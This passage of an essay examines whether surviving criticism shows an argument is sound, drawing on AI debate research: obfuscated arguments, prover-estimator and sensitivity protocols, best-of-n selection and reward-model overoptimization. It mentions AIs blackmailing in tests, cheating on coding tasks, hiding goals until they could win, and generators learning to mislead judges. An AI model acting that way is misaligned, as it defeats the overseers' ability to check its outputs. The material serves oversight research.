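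Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that training did not cover, and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that companies trained these AIs to seem friendly, so their friendliness tells us little. Barnett and colleagues say that we could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner might do that too. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think such behavior looks distinctly human. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict today's language models or how easily companies would make them friendly, but have always said the new evidence fits their theory.

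They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try. They expect a stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, can resist outside control in some ways but cannot conquer the world. During that stage, people can find and fix problems. If this is right, useful evidence should arrive before it is too late.

Yudkowsky had answered the charge before the book came out, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. He imagines a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, who points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. A skeptic expects the scheme to collapse but can't say whether it will do so within two years, so the salesman calls the skeptic's theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky compares this to a dispute over a coin. One toss could refute the claim that the coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair,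 and that is no reason to believe that it always lands heads.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the easiest theory to refute must be the best. But the fair-coin theory can still be refuted, since a fair coin has only about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. The skeptic can also ask to see the Ponzi scheme's accounts. An AI's goals are harder to inspect, and Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently clever AI to behave well until it could win.

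S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, similarly argues that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so we shouldn't be surprised that none has tried. S.K. also thinks some AI behavior really is alien, such as the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. Human drives would not be very reassuring either, given what people have done to each other.

Others defend the forecast by saying that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within an hour. Critics reply that physicists have tested the theory of decay many times, and that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where to look for the asteroid beforehand. So anyone who is confident about the outcome needs a theory that has passed tests elsewhere,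 and the two sides disagree about whether Yudkowsky and Soares have one.

There may also be no good test yet. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) take no side on whether pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction, but they suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect what drives the risk, even if the risk is real. If so, a lack of evidence would be less reassuring, but it would also be hard to justify great confidence that everyone will die.

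People who doubt the danger can protect their view too. One reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that when researchers produce dangerous behavior in an experiment, people dismiss the setup as artificial. Another says that an AI's preferences could be dangerous without being alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. A third replies that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Dropping "alien" makes the argument harder to refute, because humanlike misbehavior would no longer count against it. The revised argument may also be better, but it needs its own defense.

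Part of the dispute is whether bad behavior can count heavily as evidence while good behavior counts hardly at all. Suppose that an AI with dangerous goals misbehaves in 20% of tests and a safe one in 5%. One bad result then multiplies the odds of danger by 4, while one clean result multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. So it is reasonable to give bad results more weight. But clean results add up, and ten independent ones would reduce the odds to about 18% of what they were.

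If a dangerous AI recognizes every test and behaves exactly as a safe one would, neither good nor bad results are evidence of whether an AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that today's AIs are too weak to hide their goals, but then they have to accept good behavior as some evidence of safety. If they say instead that these AIs already hide their goals perfectly, they can't use the blackmail and cheating as evidence of danger. Barnett and colleagues face a similar choice, because friendly behavior supports their view only if a dangerous AI would be less likely than a safe one to show it.

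### What would change your mind?

Flew ended his essay by asking believers "what would have to occur or to have occurred" to disprove God's love or existence, as *Antony Flew on Religious Language* reports. Philosophical claims seldom depend on what occurs, but we can ask a similar question about them. Before a critic raises objections, the arguer should name a case, an inconsistency or a drawback that would make them give up the claim.

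A defender of the principle that responsibility requires an alternative might say that if Jones is responsible, he must have had one, even if nobody can find it. Asked what would refute the principle, they might answer, "A responsible person who had no alternative." This answer doesn't help, because they will assume a hidden alternative in every case we describe. A useful answer describes a case that both sides can recognize before they agree about the principle. For example, the defender might say they would give up the principle if Black had blocked even the first step toward a different decision and they still found themselves blaming Jones.

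The principle might be inconsistent with the defender's other judgments, for example if it excuses someone the defender firmly blames, such as the man who drinks willingly and then punches somebody. It might also have an unwelcome consequence, such as that nobody is responsible for anything. Some philosophers, like Williamson, will accept strange consequences to keep a simple theory. They can say so at the start, so that critics know not to rely on that kind of objection.

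Mitchell's partisan refuses to answer the question, and he has a point, since trust often fades without any single decisive event. But he could still say which acts would make him trust the stranger less. Even someone defending a necessary truth can answer the question. A mathematician, for example, can say she would withdraw her result if she found a mistake in her multiplication.

An arguer trained to survive objections might name only defeaters that the critic has no hope of finding. The critic should therefore also be free to suggest cases, and to ask whether each would count against the claim before arguing that any of them is real. If the arguer rejects every case and offers none, the claim would survive whether it was true or false. It may still be true, but the judge should decide by the reasons for it and give no weight to the critic's failure to refute it.

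## Arguments too long or tangled to refute

A claim can have many defeaters and still survive because no critic can find one. For example, a defender of the principle of alternate possibilities might derive it from forty numbered claims. Each is open to attack, and the defender hasn't retreated or changed what any word means. But if one of the claims is false, the critic has to work out which. Definitions that grow longer with every repair may survive partly for the same reason.

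The critic could ignore the forty claims and attack the conclusion with a counterexample, as Frankfurt did with Jones. If the counterexample works, at least one of the forty must be false. But the defender can reply that all forty claims are true, so the counterexample must be wrong, and challenge the critic to name a false one. A critic who can't may lose, even with a good counterexample.

### One bad step in a hundred

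Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is. If the judge requires the critic to name the false step, a guess has a 1% chance of being right. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, one wrong guess should lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%. A judge who checks steps at random must check fifty to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

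Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Distrusting every long argument would not solve it, since that would also reject sound ones. A critic can claim that a 100-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere even when it is sound. A judge who checks a few steps will find no error if the argument is sound, and will almost always find none if it is flawed.

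To accept a long argument, a judge also has to be very confident in each step. If an argument has 100 steps, the judge is 99% sure of each, and mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is 37%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.95% sure of each step, and few philosophical premises justify that much confidence.

### Building a flaw that nobody can find

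A generator can produce such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose it has to defend a false claim F. It picks another claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which. The generator can defend each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. Every round doubles the number of assertions but leaves exactly one false, so seven rounds produce 128 and ten produce 1,024.

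In ordinary language, the generator needs claims that sound relevant as well as uncertain. Barnes and Christiano saw people do this in experiments on physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The debaters split their claims into smaller ones and argued about one of these at a time, until they reached a claim that a judge without their expertise could decide. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

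The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had about 30 parts each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final point, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Their rules already allowed cross-examination, but questioning a debater doesn't expose a flaw that the debater can't locate either.

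A critic can sometimes explain why it cannot find the flaw. For example, a quick test can show that a 617-digit product of two large primes is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. A generator who insists that the number is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that some range does, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The judge may accept this excuse because factoring is a famously hard problem.

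A physicist may distrust an argument because similar approaches have gone wrong before, but be unable to justify that distrust to a layperson. Philosophers often have the same trouble when they suspect that an argument is wrong somewhere.

### True answers that take too long to defend

Length can also defeat a true claim, even if nobody says anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model called a feature debate. In this model, the world is a long list of facts, and the two sides take turns revealing one fact each. Neither side can lie. The judge updates correctly on each fact, but ignores the possibility that the debaters chose it to mislead, and stops listening after N facts from each side.

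If each side can reveal N facts and the answer depends on at most N, either side can reveal all of them, so the judge reaches the right answer. If the answer depends on even one more, the judge is completely wrong in the worst case. Suppose a claim is true only if twenty independent facts all hold, each with probability 1/2, and each side has ten turns. The claim is true, and the honest side reveals ten of these facts. The other side uses its turns to reveal irrelevant ones. Ten relevant facts are still unknown, so the judge gives the claim a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

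Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of the twenty facts hold, the judge stays at 50% until somebody reveals the last one.

A dishonest side can also stall by revealing a rare fact that would make the claim false unless a second, equally rare fact cancels it out. The honest side then has to use a turn to reveal the second fact. In harder versions, each objection takes several turns to answer. Something similar happens in philosophy when a critic asks in one sentence whether quantum physics refutes a theory, and a good answer takes ten pages.

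Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result of a debate depends heavily on who speaks last, it is probably a poor guide to the truth. They also found that debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the claim. Each side then does best to present its strongest evidence first, and the judge can stop once the losing side has too little left to catch up.

### Writing out every step

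Any plan to supervise AI through debate has to deal with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to these "obfuscated arguments" among the four things such a plan needs to reward the right behavior.

One solution is to require a complete argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) develop several procedures based on this idea, which in simplified form works like this:

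1. The generator writes out all its reasoning, in steps small enough for a careful person to check.
2. The critic reads everything and names a step that it expects a person to reject.
3. A person judges that step, and the verdict settles the debate.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough to judge a debate, however long the reasoning is. For example, a person would read only a few sentences of a legal contract, even if it ran to hundreds of pages. The honest side needs to do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

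The critic can now assess each of the 100 steps by predicting what a person would say about it, so it no longer has to guess which one is bad. This works only if the models predict human judgments well and people recognize a bad step when they see it. Philosophers often disagree about single steps, so they may fail to recognize a bad one even in a short argument.

The complete argument may also be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that only another AI can follow, while the version people can check is far too long to produce. The debaters could expand only the parts they disagree about, but then the critic has to know where to look for the flaw, which is the original problem.

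### Putting a probability on each step

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, lets the critic express doubt without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. The generator is the prover and the critic is the estimator:

1. The generator answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
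2. The generator splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The generator picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split this subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Let p be the critic's probability for the chosen subclaim. Let v be the probability implied by the critic's estimates in the next round or, at the end, the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). Before the rounds are weighted, the generator scores v − p if its answer was "too low" and p − v if its answer was "too high". The critic's score is the negative of the generator's.

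Now take the argument with one bad step in 100, and suppose a person can judge each step directly. The critic says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. It therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all. The generator picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true it gains 0.01, and if the step is false it loses 0.99, so its average gain is

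0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The generator gets no benefit from a flaw that neither side can find. But a dishonest critic can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. The generator then gains 0.01 whichever step it picks, so the critic receives only a very small penalty for denying a true conclusion.

The protocol deals with this by raising the stakes in each round by a factor that depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so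 ρ is 4.

With d rounds of splitting and stakes that rise by a factor of ρ each time, they prove two things:

- An honest generator that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the critic does.
- For every generator, some critic can hold its average score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly.

Together, these results give the generator a reason to answer correctly. Only the first result requires stability. A critic can therefore beat false arguments however fragile they are, but a true claim may lose if the generator can find only fragile arguments for it. The researchers accept this because they consider rejecting a true claim safer than accepting a false one.

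The results concern averages over many questions, so the judge can still get some of them wrong. The critic's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so it could not feasibly assess 100 at once. The generator could instead split the argument in half seven times, which is enough for 128 steps. Each split then has a ρ of 2, but the generator's guaranteed score falls to 1/256. Training would need about a hundred debates to get a useful signal, which is hardly better than checking every step. The protocol saves effort only if the argument still holds with some mistakes in it.

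The 2025 version of the theorem had its own error, because it defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and corrected the error.

### Arguments that can lose a few steps

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same idea of stability in a simpler protocol. The generator splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to them, the generator loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on it.

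Their example is a claim we would accept if most of 99 published papers were correct and supported it. The table shows how easily random checks would expose a false claim of this kind, in the cases hardest for the critic. It assumes a judge can tell whether a single paper or step is sound.

| What the generator says | Fewest false items if the conclusion is false | Found by one check | Found by ten checks |
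|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 26% | 96% |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% | 20% |
| All 100 steps of the argument are true | 1 of 100 | 1% | 10% |

If the generator's answer is wrong, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so the critic wins with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d rounds. Repeating the debate raises the critic's chances. The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which parts are false. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

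Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Finding a flaw reliably then takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater, but they also need either reasoning that can tolerate some wrong answers or a special algebraic structure that human judgments are unlikely to have.

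Barnes and Christiano suggested in 2020 that we could trust a large argument only if it was small enough to search at random or would remain correct unless it had many flaws. The later work makes this restriction precise but doesn't remove it.

The restriction is severe for philosophy. A derivation of the principle of alternate possibilities from forty claims would fail the test, because one false claim is enough to ruin the derivation. Many good deductive arguments would fail too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in a form a computer can check, and leave the rest to debate. A computer could confirm that the principle follows from the forty claims, but the critic would still have to find out whether all the claims are true.

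Williamson's way of defending a simple theory does better because he appeals to its fit with many of our judgments about cases and expects a few of them to be wrong. If many of the judgments are wrong because they share a bad assumption, a random check is more likely to pick a wrong one. But this helps only if the judge recognizes the mistake, and a judge who shares the assumption will not.

### Trying it with language models

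The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good enough critic exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so the proof doesn't show how to train one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, tried to train one with small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged in place of a human.

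The researchers trained the critic to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to reward the generator, partly for finding subclaims where the critic was wrong. Neither learned much:

- The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities did not become reliably better.
- The generator's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behavior.
- The generator's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.
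- The judge's verdicts were inconsistent, so the rewards often had little to do with which answers were correct.

These problems made one another worse. Irrelevant subclaims are hard to judge, and the critic learns little from unreliable verdicts. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

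Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and say that scale was not the only cause of the failures. But they also list the small models and short debates among the likely causes, and their experiments can't separate these explanations. They also never tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. These models failed to learn the game, but the results don't show whether stronger ones could learn it or whether the protocol would then prevent obfuscation. Debate training has worked better for Kenton and colleagues, whose critic attacked a whole solution instead of assigning probabilities to its parts.

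Most philosophical arguments have no such strict format. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine less structured debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Barnes and Christiano also saw people use obfuscated arguments in free-form debates, but how much the tactic helped was less clear, because a dishonest debater could also be vague, change the subject or misinterpret the opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that on some questions the best strategy for both the honest and the dishonest debater may produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, which would end the debate in a stalemate.

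## What survival proves when the critic never changes

Even when a judge can't tell whether an argument is right or just too tangled to refute, how much its survival should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often unsound claims survive compared with sound ones. A sound claim here is one that is true and supported by a good argument.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is sound after it survives are

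odds before × P(survives | sound) / P(survives | unsound)

If unsound claims survive as often as sound ones, the fraction equals 1 and survival proves nothing.

Suppose 30% of a generator's claims are sound, and the critic passes 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. A sound claim is then 8 times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so passing raises the odds that a claim is sound from 3 to 7 to 24 to 7, a probability of 0.77. If the critic passed every sound claim, this probability would rise only to 0.81. If it instead passed half as many unsound claims, or 5%, the probability would rise to 0.87. A judge with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it on catching bad arguments.

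### One claim in many wordings

Now suppose the generator rewords a rejected claim without fixing anything and tries again, and that the critic's verdict on each version is independent of the others. If the judge learns only that some version passed within n attempts, the probability that the claim is sound is

0.3(1 − 0.2ⁿ) / [0.3(1 − 0.2ⁿ) + 0.7(1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

| Attempts allowed | Sound claims that pass | Unsound claims that pass | Probability that a survivor is sound |
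|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 5 | almost all | 41% | 0.51 |
| 10 | almost all | 65% | 0.40 |
| 20 | almost all | 88% | 0.33 |

With enough attempts everything passes, and the probability falls back to the original 0.3. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) applies the same formula to medical research, where the probability falls even without cheating if several teams test one hypothesis and people notice only the team that got a positive result.

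These figures assume that the judge doesn't know how many attempts failed. Each rejection divides the odds that a claim is sound by 4.5 (0.9/0.2). A claim that passes on exactly the second attempt has a 0.43 probability of being sound. One that passes on exactly the third has a probability of 0.145, which is lower than before the critic saw it. The 0.51 for success within five attempts is an average over all these cases, and more than half of the survivors passed the first time. When the failures are hidden, the judge therefore overrates claims that failed at first and underrates those that passed the first time.

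A rejection should count for less if the generator then repaired the claim. After one rejection, the unrevised claim has only an 8.7% chance of being sound. But if revision turns an unsound claim into a sound one at least 23% of the time, and never does the reverse, passing on the second attempt is at least as strong evidence of soundness as passing on the first. The judge therefore needs both the number of versions and the changes between them.

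Retrying also does no harm if the critic ignores wording, because such a critic gives every version of a claim the same verdict. The claims that survive are the ones that would have passed without retries. The harm shown in the table occurs when the critic's verdict depends partly on phrasing or luck.

### A new claim each time

The generator could instead discard each rejected claim and propose a different one until one passes. If each new claim has a 30% chance of being sound, the survivor has a 0.77 probability of being sound, whether it was the first or the twentieth. The earlier rejections don't count against it because they were of other claims.

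Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result. Let a be the probability that a candidate is both sound and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a sound candidate after N attempts is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are sound, and N does not affect it. The second is the chance that the critic accepts something, which rises with N. In our example a is 0.24 and s is 0.31, so the chance of getting a sound claim rises from 24% with one attempt to 65% with five and 76% with ten. A philosopher who defends a tenth theory after abandoning nine may deserve as much trust as one who got it right the first time, but a philosopher who has defended the same theory in ten wordings does not.

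New drafts from one model are often less independent than this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar calculates that they would solve only 61%, based on the model's success rate on each problem. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

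Because problems differ in difficulty, a candidate that passes only after many failed attempts is also less trustworthy. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that passed the basic tests for those problems were more likely to be wrong.

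Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that 50% of drafts are sound on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones. On average 30% of drafts are still sound, and a draft that passes on the first attempt still has a 0.77 probability of being sound. But the generator quickly finds a draft that passes on the easy questions, so most drafts that pass late answer hard ones. A draft that passes on the tenth attempt has only a 0.50 probability of being sound.

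Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop making attempts, assuming that a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes loses points. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. In our example, the generator should stop after nine attempts if accepting an unsound claim loses as many points as accepting a sound one earns, and after three if it loses twice as many.

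### Does the search count against the survivor?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed Popper's idea of a severe test into a general account of evidence. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very likely have agreed less if it were false. If the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

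In our example, an unsound claim has a 90% chance of failing if it gets one attempt. If the generator can reword the claim after each failure, the chance that it never passes falls to 35% with ten attempts and 12% with twenty. Allowing more attempts makes the test much weaker, even though the claim that passes may look exactly the same.

One of Mayo's examples is a model that researchers at Duke University built to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient. They were supposed to test it on samples they had not used to build it, but a whistleblower reported that they had removed more than half the samples and kept only those that fit best. When outsiders applied the same methods but kept the test samples separate from those used to build the model, the predictions were no better than chance. A generator does much the same thing when its output includes only the objections it answered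 well.

Mayo separates how well people have tested a claim from how probable it is. Long before 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they didn't regard the claim as well tested until that year. Similarly, most people find it obvious that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. If the principle survives a critic who has never thought of anything like Frankfurt's example, it may still be probable, but nobody has tested it severely.

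Some statisticians think the search should not matter once the results are in. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo answers van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who measure evidence by how probable the observed data are under each of two hypotheses. On this view, researchers who stop collecting data as soon as they get the result they want have the same evidence as researchers who planned that number of observations from the start. Mayo objects that a researcher who may collect data for as long as necessary can always get strong evidence for a false hypothesis.

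Our figure of 0.145 for a claim that passes on the third attempt fits her opponents' view because it doesn't depend on when the generator planned to stop. The judge must still see both rejections for the figure to apply. Given the full record, both sides would be wary of this claim.

They are more likely to disagree about the generator that proposes a new claim each time. If none of its claims were sound, it would still have a 65% chance of getting one past the critic in ten attempts. Mayo raises a similar problem about researchers who search a failed drug trial for some group of patients who did better. If the search was very likely to find such a group even with a drug that did nothing, she denies that finding one is good evidence. A Bayesian can reply that 30% of the claims are sound, so the survivor's probability of being sound is still 0.77.

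The Bayesian is right if the 30% is right, but in philosophy nobody knows this number. If only 3% of the generator's claims are sound, a survivor has a 0.20 probability of being sound. Counting the rejected claims helps, because the critic would pass about 31% of all claims if 30% were sound, but only 12% if 3% were. A judge who sees a hundred claims and their verdicts could probably tell which rate is right, provided the critic's error rates are known, but a judge who sees only the survivor can't. Even a generator that starts over each time should therefore report how many claims it discarded.

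### Learning what the critic misses

So far, unsound claims have had a fixed 10% chance of passing. But a critic that never changes keeps missing the same flaws, and a generator can learn what they are. If it learns to get 30% of its unsound claims past the critic, a survivor's probability of being sound falls from 0.77 to 0.53. At 80%, unsound claims pass as often as sound ones, so survival proves nothing. Above 80%, they pass more often than sound ones, and survival becomes a reason to doubt a claim.

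For example, if the critic always uses the version of Frankfurt's story in which Black acts before Jones decides, a generator can pass every time by reading "could" in Moore's sense.

Asking the critic several times doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it examines each claim three times and the majority decides. If every unsound claim has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, only 2.8% get a majority, and a survivor's probability of being sound rises to 0.93. But suppose one unsound claim in eight has an 80% chance of passing each time and the rest never pass. The average chance of passing is still 10%, but the majority vote multiplies the pass rates of sound and unsound claims by the same factor, 1.12, so a survivor's probability of being sound stays at 0.77.

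Iyengar shows that when the generator has many attempts, adding votes makes survivors less trustworthy whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened with real AI judges on MATH-500, a set of math problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. It didn't happen on GPQA, a set of science questions.

More capable generators may be better at producing errors that pass. Iyengar found that basic tests wrongly accept a larger share of the incorrect programs written by stronger models. Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. These findings can both be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For conceptual questions, it's not clear that stronger models are right much more often, so their ability to produce errors that pass might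 matter more.

Statisticians have a similar problem when they reuse test data. They normally build a model on one set of data and test it on another, but they often adjust the model after seeing the result and test it on the same data again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the danger in a simulation. They generated 10,000 random features and a random label for each data point, so no model could predict the labels of new data more than 50% of the time. They then kept features that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the test data, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model scored over 63% on the test data, but about 50% on fresh data.

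A fixed critic's stock of objections resembles the test data. The generator doesn't need to see the objections in advance, because each verdict reveals something about them. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the harm this can do. Suppose that any argument written without feedback would have at most a 0.1% chance of misleading the test. After k yes-or-no answers, the writer could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, so the chance is at most

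2ᵏ × 0.1%

After five answers this is 3.2%, and after ten it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The actual harm may be much smaller, but a critic that explains its objections in full sentences reveals far more each time than a yes-or-no answer would.

An answer reveals less when it is expected. If the judge ends the process after the first rejection, ten verdicts can form only 11 sequences instead of 1,024. Dwork and colleagues use this idea to let analysts reuse test data more times. In one method, the analyst learns only that a result holds up, unless the training and test data clearly disagree. If they do, the analyst gets the test result with random noise added. With this method, the model built on noise no longer appeared to work.

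A judge who hides some cases from the generator could similarly tell it only whether its answers were acceptable, and end the process after a few failures. The mathematical guarantees wouldn't fully carry over, because they usually require the test data to be a random sample, and a critic's objections are not a random sample of an argument's possible flaws. Still, the judge should expect hidden cases to become less useful with reuse, and replace them.

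### When the highest scores are mostly error

If the judge gives scores instead of passing or rejecting arguments, best-of-n selection can do harm even though every draft is new and the generator learns nothing. The best-known measurements come from OpenAI in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then picked the answers that a smaller model scored highest and checked what the large one thought of them. As n increased, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

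R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator normally writes, and α and β depend on the smaller model. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The peak is broad because d grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. If the peak were at 100 candidates, choosing from 10 would give 86% of the maximum improvement, choosing from 1,000 would give 92%, and choosing from 60,000 would give 56%.

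Ordinary noise can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, both following bell curves, the highest-scoring answer will be worse than its score suggests, but a higher score will still mean better quality on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from unusual answers, for which the patterns the smaller model learned no longer hold. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but not of extremely long ones. A judge of arguments might similarly learn that careful writers qualify their claims, and then give the highest score to a paper that consists mostly of qualifications.

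The generators in this experiment were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curve might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the judge. They had also fitted a similar curve, d(α − β log d), for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also describes newer methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate scoring model.

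In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain when to expect a fall. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The group with the higher average score usually wins when there are few candidates, but the group whose scores are more spread out wins when there are many, because it produces more extreme values. As the number of candidates grows, results can therefore improve throughout, worsen throughout, improve and then worsen, or worsen and then improve.

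Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves. Right answers have the higher average, μ_c compared with μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ_w compared with σ_c. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If right answers average 1 with a spread of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a spread of 1.25, best-of-n stops being safe at about 3,000 candidates. If the spread of wrong answers is 1.5, it stops being safe at about seven. So a fairly small change in how much wrong answers vary can decide whether best-of-n is safe.

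The scores of bad philosophical arguments may well vary more than those of good ones. A sound argument for a definite claim always gives the critic something to attack, which may limit its score, while an evasive argument can be hopeless or nearly impossible to fault. Nobody seems to have measured this. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the turning point without an answer key, by dividing the scores into two groups and assuming the group with the higher average is correct. In philosophy, that assumption is often what we want to check.

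A stronger judge used to measure quality can also be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with reinforcement learning and newer models. When the training judge scored answers immediately, they saw the familiar pattern of its scores rising while the reference judge's fell. When it reasoned first, both judges' scores stayed high, but partly because the generator had learned to write answers that misled the reference judge too. The two scores alone would therefore have made the training look successful.

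Selecting against a fixed critic can still be worthwhile. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding a fixed critic usually made the selected answers more accurate than selecting against the judge alone.

### Survivors that say less

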